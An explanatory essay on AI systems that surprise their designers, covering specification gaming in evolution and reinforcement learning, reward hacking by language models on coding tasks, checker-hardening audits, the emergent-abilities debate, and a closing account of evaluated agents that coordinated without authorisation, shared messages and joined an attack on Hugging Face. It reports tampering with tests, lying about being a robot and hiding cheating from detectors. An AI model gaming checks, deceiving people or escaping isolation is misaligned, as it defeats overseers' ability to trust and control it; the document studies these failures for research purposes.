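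The source to which a surprise is attributed can also depend on how the researchers fixed it. Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained teams of agents to fight small battles in *StarCraft II*. The agents' rewards rose because they had learned to leave the area that the training software controlled, at which point the game's own computer player took over and fought for them. The team fixed this by changing the boundary, so in their 2026 collection of such stories, Dharna and colleagues classify it as a flaw in the environment. They note that it would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the team had instead penalised agents for leaving.

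### How researchers collected the stories

Lehman and colleagues gathered the 90-odd submissions for their earlier collection through mailing lists on digital evolution. The 2018 version has 27 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers, and a later version has 32. The collection appeared in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020.

The 2018 version has four categories. "Selection gone wild" covers scores that reward something other than what the researcher meant, as with Sims's towers. "Unintended debugging" covers errors in software or hardware that evolution exposes. For example, in a 1997 student contest, programs played a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved network won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. When its opponents tried to enlarge their record of the board to include that square, they ran out of memory and crashed.

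"Exceeded expectations" covers legitimate solutions that were better than the researchers thought possible. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici expected their two-wheeled robots to evolve a textbook method of steering towards a light. Many instead evolved to spin towards it, which looked inefficient but still worked at high speeds, when the textbook method reacted too slowly. The last category, "convergence with biology", covers results that resemble nature, including Tierra's parasites. Ray had expected to spend years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but the parasites and their successors appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

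Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, who helped to organise that collection, also worked on its 2026 sequel, in which Dharna and colleagues cover machine learning more widely. They present 26 anecdotes representing the work of more than 100 researchers. They count 16 as new and took the other ten from interviews, publications and other public sources. They called for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and mostly left out tests staged to see whether a model would deceive or threaten someone.

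They sort the stories into five overlapping categories: better-than-human performance, flawed rewards, flawed environments, pretrained models and scientific discovery. The pretrained models category describes a type of system rather than a type of surprise, and most of its cases would also fit under flawed rewards or flawed environments.

One of these cases comes from *NetHack*, a 1987 dungeon exploration game. Martin Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgements of what looked like progress to train an agent, which had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agent instead stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters keep changing their appearance. The program that checked for success accepted a monster that happened to look like the Oracle, and so recorded success in an unprecedented 40 per cent of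 attempts. Agents trained with earlier methods hadn't found this trick. The researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had led their agent to explore more of the game.

Julien Pourcel and colleagues had one language model write programming puzzles and a second label the skills each puzzle required. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed skills the code didn't use. The second model copied these skills into its labels, so the collection appeared varied. The researchers solved this by showing the second model only the code. Dharna and colleagues describe the first model as lying, but a system that keeps any puzzle with a new label would favour such comments even if the model wasn't trying to deceive.

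A third case took place in a real machine. Martin Riedmiller's team and physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a reactor that holds hot plasma in place. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible, but it did so partly with coils meant for another purpose, which strained the machine mechanically. After the physicists asked the team not to do this again, the team took those coils out of the network's control and retrained it. Unlike the *NetHack* agent, the network had done its task, and the surprise came from an unwritten limit that any engineer on the project would have respected.

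### How far hand-picked stories can be trusted

Both collections conclude that surprises are common, but neither counts the experiments that went as expected. The 90 submissions would represent a rate of 9 per cent if they came from 1,000 experiments, but only 0.09 per cent if they came from 100,000. The true rate could also be higher than the submissions suggest, because researchers often fix a bug without reporting it.

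The sequel is also not an independent check on the first collection. Two people helped organise both, and both include experiments Clune worked on. The sequel's organisers approached some researchers directly because they had already heard a good story from them, sometimes over drinks at a conference.

First-hand accounts are more reliable than retellings, which can leave out what people did to produce a result. Media reports in 2023 said that OpenAI's GPT-4 had hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs, and had lied about being a robot. Dharna and colleagues point out that the researchers had suggested hiring someone, provided the account and carried out the model's commands. The model did come up with the lie itself, claiming to have impaired vision.

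Even a first-hand account usually relies on what a researcher later remembers expecting. The evidence of surprise is better when the researcher expected something specific that turned out to be wrong. In 2014 Mario Krenn wrote a program that designed quantum optics experiments from standard laboratory equipment, searching for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. He gave it two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons that matched in one of three ways, and assumed that the entanglement could have at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later the program had found a design with ten. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair, but in the program's design all four photons came from one crystal or the other, with both possibilities present at once, which added the extra dimension.

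### Creativity or oversight

Lehman and colleagues call evolution creative. A sceptic can reply that the algorithm just searches a space of possible solutions set up by the designer, and that people call a result creative only because the designer overlooked that part of the space. On this view, Sims's falling tower is better evidence of what Sims overlooked than of creativity in evolution.

Lehman and colleagues use psychology's standard definition of creativity, which requires originality and effectiveness but not surprise, foresight or intention. They argue that it would be parochial not to call evolution creative if people would call a human creative for the same invention.

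Finding a useful solution is an achievement even if the solution was already in the search space, just as writing a poem is an achievement even though every poem is already in the set of possible strings of letters. Avida's 26 instructions allow 26⁵⁰, or about 6 × 10⁷⁰, different genomes of 50 instructions. No designer could look through them all, and Lenski's populations tried only millions of genomes each.

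The standard definition has a different problem. It doesn't specify what a solution must be effective at or who must find it original. GenProg's empty list was effective at passing the test but useless for sorting. Peter Bentley's evolutionary design system produced several working tables, one of which stayed in use for nearly two decades. The tables were effective, but the ordinary four-legged design among them was hardly original.

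Originality can also depend on timing. In 2022 a learning method called M-FOS found "extortion" strategies, which secure one player the larger share of any gains in a repeated game. William Press and Freeman Dyson had published such strategies in 2012. Dharna and colleagues suggest that with slightly different timing, the result could have been considered a machine's discovery. Krenn's program had also rediscovered a technique from an experiment in the early 1990s that he didn't know about. But nobody had connected that technique with entanglement before, and Krenn and his colleagues then applied the idea to many other cases by hand.

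On the sceptic's account, the falling tower and Krenn's ten-dimensional design are alike, because the researchers had overlooked both. The standard definition of creativity distinguishes them if "effective" means effective at the task and not just high-scoring. Sims wanted creatures that could move themselves along, which the tower couldn't do, while Krenn's program found the more complex form of entanglement he wanted. We can call that design creative without claiming that the program understood it.

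### What changes with the method of learning

Evolution, reinforcement learning and pretrained models all produce surprises through flawed scores, simulators and tests, including simulators that are themselves neural networks. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the video game *Doom*. The agent learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, which exploited the network's errors and would have failed in the real game.

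Dharna and colleagues also argue that different methods arrive at similar exploits. Their example is a simulated humanoid that Sumeet Batra and colleagues trained with a method that includes reinforcement learning. When the researchers let attempts continue after a fall, the humanoid learned to slide on its hips with its feet barely touching the ground, much as Cully's evolved six-legged robot had walked on its elbows. But both teams had searched for gaits with every possible amount of foot contact, including none, so the similarity may come more from that shared measure than from the learning methods. In a stronger example, reinforcement learning could change a walker's body and produced exploits closely related to Sims's towers.

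Surprises often depend more on what the learner can change than on how it learns. In Cheney's soft-robot work, evolution could make the physics less accurate because it controlled the robots' size. An agent with a fixed body could not have done this. Programs can change more, whether random mutation or a language model writes them. GenProg's programs deleted the files that held the correct answers. In FunSearch, which uses a language model to write code that solves mathematical problems, some programs tampered with the answers used to check them.

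Pretrained models do add knowledge of how people write and how tests usually look. Random mutation would be very unlikely to produce a comment that misleads a reader about what a program does. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a long set of unrelated documents and asked Claude 3 Opus a question about it. The model found the sentence and added that someone might have put it there as a joke or to test its attention. Ofria's organisms needed many generations of mutation and selection before they behaved differently in his test, whereas Claude made its remark immediately, though it still answered the question and gained nothing by noticing.

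Dharna and colleagues say that pretrained models "supercharge" the older failures. They give cases that support the claim that such models can exploit a system in new ways, but they don't compare how often different methods do so on the same task. The nearest thing to a comparison comes from *Minecraft*, with mixed results. OpenAI's researchers trained a model on videos of people playing, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make tools. It learned to trigger the reward for making an item without making one, which left it unable to progress. A version that specialised in the first few minutes of human play avoided this problem. The researchers thought it was better at gathering materials and making basic tools, so it could reach the larger rewards that came from using them.

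## How far learned behaviour can be predicted

Someone who had read about Sims's creatures could have guessed that the hide-and-seek agents would exploit something in their simulator, but it would have been much harder to guess that the seekers would ride on boxes. A forecast can be about whether agents will find any exploit, which one they will find, when it will become the dominant strategy, or whether it will reappear in a new run.

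### Four forecasts

It is often safe to predict that some exploit exists. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, had three language models deliberately try to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five collections that test software agents. The models found a way to pass without doing the task in 409 cases, or 22 per cent. If the same rate applied to 20 unrelated tasks, the chance that at least one had such a flaw would be

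1 − 0.78²⁰ ≈ 0.993

The models had instructions to cheat, so this audit measures how many flaws a determined agent can find. An agent trying to do the task may never come across them.

Predicting which exploit an agent will find is harder because many exploits combine rules that look harmless separately. Box surfing combined only two, one for movement and one for grabbing objects, and OpenAI's researchers had written both without foreseeing the exploit. A simulator with 20 rules has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and few designers check them all. A single task can also have several flaws. On one task in the audit, agents could cheat in three separate ways, by faking software packages, running processes or program files.

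Predicting when an exploit will emerge is useful because researchers can stop a run before it takes over. Researchers can also usefully estimate how often an exploit will recur across many runs, even when they can't predict whether it will appear in a particular one. In Avida, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU when all nine functions earned rewards. Nobody could have predicted which 23, but the result supports a forecast that about 13 to 33 of another 50 populations would evolve it under the same conditions, allowing for chance in both sets of runs.

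### Programs that must be run

The argument that some programs can only be predicted by running them draws on results such as the halting problem. If a program P could always determine whether any given program would eventually stop, a programmer could write a second program that runs P on the second program's own code. The second program would then run forever if P predicted that it would stop, and stop if P predicted that it would run forever. P would be wrong about this program, so P cannot exist. The halting problem is therefore called undecidable, meaning that no single method can always answer it correctly.

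López-Díaz and colleagues cite formal proofs that open-ended evolution requires undecidability. Those proofs concern systems with infinitely many possible states, but their own experiments ran for a million steps on networks of 100 on-off nodes, each network having 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible states. If such a network's rules are deterministic, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. Its future is therefore decidable in principle, although a computer that ran a billion steps per second could need 40 trillion years to find the repetition.

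The halting problem has even less bearing on a run of fixed length, because anyone can find out what a program does in its first million steps by running it for that long. Some programs can't be predicted with much less computation than it takes to run them, and no shortcut works for all programs. But a forecaster rarely needs a shortcut that works for every program, or every detail of one run. With Sims's falling towers, for example, it would have been enough to predict that tall creatures would score well, without knowing their exact shapes.

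### Small runs as forecasts of larger ones

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tested whether training runs that use little compute can predict ones that use more. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on coding tasks with one of two known loopholes. They defined the onset of cheating as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts used the loophole. The onset depended on the order of the tasks, the number of attempts per task, the learning rate and chance, as well as on the model's initial rate of cheating.

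Chance and the number of attempts affect when a model learns to cheat. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of cheating on each attempt, there is a 28 per cent chance that 16 attempts will include at least one cheat for training to reward, and a 73 per cent chance that 64 attempts will. Deng and colleagues found that more attempts per task made cheating start earlier, as did arranging the tasks from easy to hard.

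For each task, the simulator stores only the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, will cheat or will do something else, rather than modelling the billions of numbers in a neural network. At each simulated step, it draws some attempts at random and adjusts the probabilities, including those for other tasks, using a rule fitted to real training runs. Repeating the simulation many times gives a range of likely onset times.

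The team fitted the rule to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the onset for a model with 4 billion under eight unseen combinations of training settings:

| Source of the forecast | Typical error in the median onset | Rank correlation across settings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs with the target settings | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The simulator could outperform five real runs because results vary a lot between runs, and it could produce 100 simulated ones. The researchers also used it to choose an order of tasks that let training continue for 96.6 per cent longer before cheating took over.

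This is good evidence that small runs can predict timing, but the loopholes were already known, and the larger model used the same pool of tasks and was only about seven times the size of the smaller one. The simulator cannot represent a kind of cheating that its three categories don't distinguish. A small trial can also miss a behaviour. In hide-and-seek, training with small batches never reached ramp defence, so a small-batch trial would not have revealed box surfing.

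### What repeats between runs

The hide-and-seek strategies appeared in the same order in three runs with different seeds. Some of that order follows from the game, since hiders gain nothing by locking ramps until seekers have learned to use them. Someone who knew the six strategies could have predicted most of their order, but not how long each would take or whether the last two would appear.

AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program, showed a similar mixture. David Silver, one of its creators, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that during 40 days of self-play it discovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then abandoned some of them for sequences nobody had known. A Go expert could have predicted the standard sequences much better than the new ones.

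In Core War, champions from separate runs grew more alike in which opponents they beat, although the similarity was weak. Their code did not grow more alike. These results would help someone predict a new champion's score more than its method.

Such regularities hold only under the conditions that produced them. Hide-and-seek agents reached fewer stages when the researchers removed the walls and reduced other random variation, and EQU never evolved when simpler functions were not rewarded. Prediction therefore requires knowing which changes in the conditions matter, and the only reliable way to find out is to vary the conditions.

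### Mapping when agents coordinate

Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varied grid size and agent density in a task where agents moved on a square grid towards a single goal. They gained 1 point on reaching it and lost 0.005 for each step. The grids were 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells wide, and agents filled between about 3 and 50 per cent of the cells. The study tested 19 combinations, leaving out the largest grid at the highest density, and ran each with 50 seeds for up to 1,500 training episodes.

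The study measures coordination as the share of test episodes in which every agent reaches the goal. Its second measure is stability:

S = 1 − v / v_max

Here v is the variance of the errors in the agents' predictions of future reward, and v_max is the highest v among the 19 combinations. Large, varying errors can mean that the agents keep changing one another's situation as they learn.

Yamaguchi then set a reference point at the 60th percentile of each measure and calculated how far each combination lay from it:

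d = √((coordination − its reference)² + (S − its reference)²)

The boundaries between the three regimes lie at a distance of about 0.4:

| Regime | Where it occurs | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | Small grids, few agents; d above 0.4 | Agents reliably reach the goal together |
| Fragile | Between the boundaries; d below 0.4 | Coordination repeatedly collapses and recovers |
| Jammed or disordered | Large or crowded grids; d above 0.4 | Coordination fails and doesn't recover |

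Sixteen agents settled into coordination on a grid 16 cells wide, but 18 agents on a grid 24 cells wide kept losing and regaining it. The number of agents was nearly the same, so the size of the grid evidently mattered too.

The map is a useful description, but its boundaries are less certain than the word "phase" implies. Because the reference points are percentiles of the study's own data, about 40 per cent of the combinations will usually count as high on each measure, however well the agents do. Nineteen combinations are also too few to show whether a boundary is sharp. The learners were independent only in how they acted, because they all shared one network and one store of experience.

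The measure of coordination could produce a collapse by itself. Suppose each agent has a 95 per cent chance of reaching the goal, regardless of the others:

| Agents | Chance that all arrive |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 16 | 44% |
| 64 | 4% |
| 256 | 0.0002% |

Coordination would seem to disappear in large groups even though each agent was as capable as before. Reporting the average share of agents that arrive would help distinguish this apparent loss from real jamming.

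Each agent's observations included a label identifying it. When Yamaguchi removed the labels, prediction errors stayed low, density no longer affected success, and the three regimes disappeared. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents drive the instability. Low errors may also mean that agents rarely reached the goal and so had little reward to predict. The study doesn't test whether the map can forecast, which would require fitting it to some combinations and predicting the rest.

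### Why gradual learning can produce a sudden change

A dispute about language models depends on the same arithmetic. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small models lack but which appear suddenly above a certain size. "Emergent" refers here to the sudden jump, a different sense from that in "emergent strategy". In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps might be an artefact of the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises both positions.

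Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a test gives credit only if all ten are right:

| Chance that each token is right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten are right | 0.1% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% | 90.4% |

A steady improvement in single tokens looks like a long period of failure followed by rapid success. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a general form of the argument. If Z is the underlying score of a model of size s and τ is the pass mark, the test reports

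A(s) = P(Z > τ)

If Z rises smoothly with the logarithm of s and has no random variation, A still jumps from 0 to 1 when Z crosses the pass mark.

The choice of measure doesn't seem to explain every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear once a model's error in predicting text falls below a threshold, even when researchers use a continuous measure. Lu and colleagues, quoted in the same paper, question the abilities themselves and attribute them to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt.

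In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation, based on variation between runs. They trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually as models grew. But if that share goes from 45 to 55 per cent, the more common result changes from failure to success, so a researcher who trains one model of each size is likely to see a jump.

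The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error. They also found two groups when they gave a multiple-choice test to 80 versions of a language model with half a billion parameters. To save computing time, they randomised only the model's last layers and then continued training, so this is weaker evidence about models trained entirely from scratch. One change did seem abrupt, as no run below a minimum size learned long addition, while a few runs just above it learned it very well.

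Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside language models for the cause of emergent capabilities. They studied models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that repeated an earlier one. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some smaller models never did. The probability a model gave to the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between two saved versions.

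The leap coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one. The task required one part of the network to attend to the previous token and another to find what should be copied. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the improvement by transferring the later version's attention patterns into the version saved just before the leap. Most saved versions were 1,000 training steps apart, so the change may have been gradual within that interval.

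These results suggest that an individual jump can be real even when the probability of a jump changes smoothly, so the choice of metric can't explain every reported jump.

Strategies that need several parts can appear suddenly for a similar reason. A seeker gains little from moving a ramp to a fort if it can't yet climb the ramp, or from climbing a ramp that is in the wrong place. Gradual learning by an opponent can also cause a sudden change in strategy. Suppose that seekers on foot succeed unless the hiders finish a fort, while seekers using a ramp succeed in 30 per cent of games whether or not the hiders finish one. As the hiders gradually go from finishing a fort in 60 per cent of games to 80 per cent, success on foot falls from 40 to 20 per cent, and the seekers' best choice switches to the ramp when the hiders reach 70 per cent.

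### Finding failures in advance

Researchers can look for exploits before training begins. Zeng and colleagues automated this with a loop in which one language model tries to cheat on a task and another repairs the program that checks the answers. They first move the checking program to a separate environment where the agent can't alter it. The attacking model is weaker than the agents the repairs are meant to stop, but it can read the program's code, which partly makes up for this. The system accepts a repair only if it passes a review, known legitimate solutions still pass, and a model can still solve the task without help.

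These are the results on 102 tasks with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, as the final attacker:

| Share of attempts | Original tasks | Checker moved | After repeated repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful cheating, no hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Successful cheating with access to the checker's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Legitimate solutions | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The repairs blocked most casual cheating with little effect on legitimate solutions, but an attacker that could read the checker's code still succeeded more than half the time. Before the repairs, Opus 5 could cheat without hints on 295 tasks across all the collections. After the repairs, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of those tasks. Some of the 201 may still be vulnerable, because an attack that works one time in five fails three times in a row about half the time.

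Searches can also raise false alarms. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a model that searched for wrong code changes that would still pass a task's tests. When the model hadn't seen the correct change, 28 of the 91 "exploits" it submitted were the correct change. The paper also reports that 19.4 per cent of 873 solutions from data used to train a coding model had passed their tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a case that the task described.

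Varying the environment removes exploits that rely on a fixed pattern, such as the alternating food and poison that Ellefsen's networks learned to use. It also shows which results depend on a particular setting. But more variety gives agents more to discover, so it can also lead to new strategies. Varying the environment works best as a test when researchers hold some variations back from training.

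Opponents trained against a frozen policy can show how that policy fails, as they did with the Go program KataGo. This method tests a policy that already exists, so it doesn't predict what further training will produce. Researchers could repeat the attack on versions saved during training to see whether a weakness grows.

Tracking early signs can warn researchers during a run. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) combines three ratings of a model into a score that rises before the model cheats often. Averaged over the runs, the score crossed 0.35 at about training step 124, and cheating reached a sustained rate of 25 per cent at about step 164. A warning 40 steps ahead would give researchers time to pause, but the threshold describes runs they had already seen, so it needs testing on new ones.

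Some changes may give no such warning. In the repetition task, the probability of the right answer was almost useless for predicting the coming leap. A warning sign can also stop working if researchers train against it. Deng and colleagues point out that when the reward includes a penalty from a program that detects cheating, models may learn to hide cheating instead of stopping.

### What carries over to current models

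Several of these results come from pretrained models. The audits show that current models can find flaws in many tasks, and Deng's experiments show that the timing of a known exploit can be partly predictable. For the largest models, researchers have more difficulty establishing whether an exploit would recur in a new training run, because few organisations can afford to train one ten times with different seeds. They can run a finished model on the same task thousands of times, but this measures how often that model repeats a behaviour, and another model trained in the same way might behave differently.

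In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated without authorisation while the company was evaluating them. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. As in hide-and-seek, agents working towards a score coordinated in a way the designers hadn't planned. But the hide-and-seek agents developed their teamwork from random movements over millions of games, whereas OpenAI's agents began with models trained on human writing, which includes a great deal about teamwork, computer security and cheating. They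 could also explain plans to one another in words. Their coordination developed within days, so counting episodes of practice would have been a poor way to predict it. METR warns that its records were incomplete and that it relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse them. One incident is also too little evidence to estimate how often such coordination would happen again.
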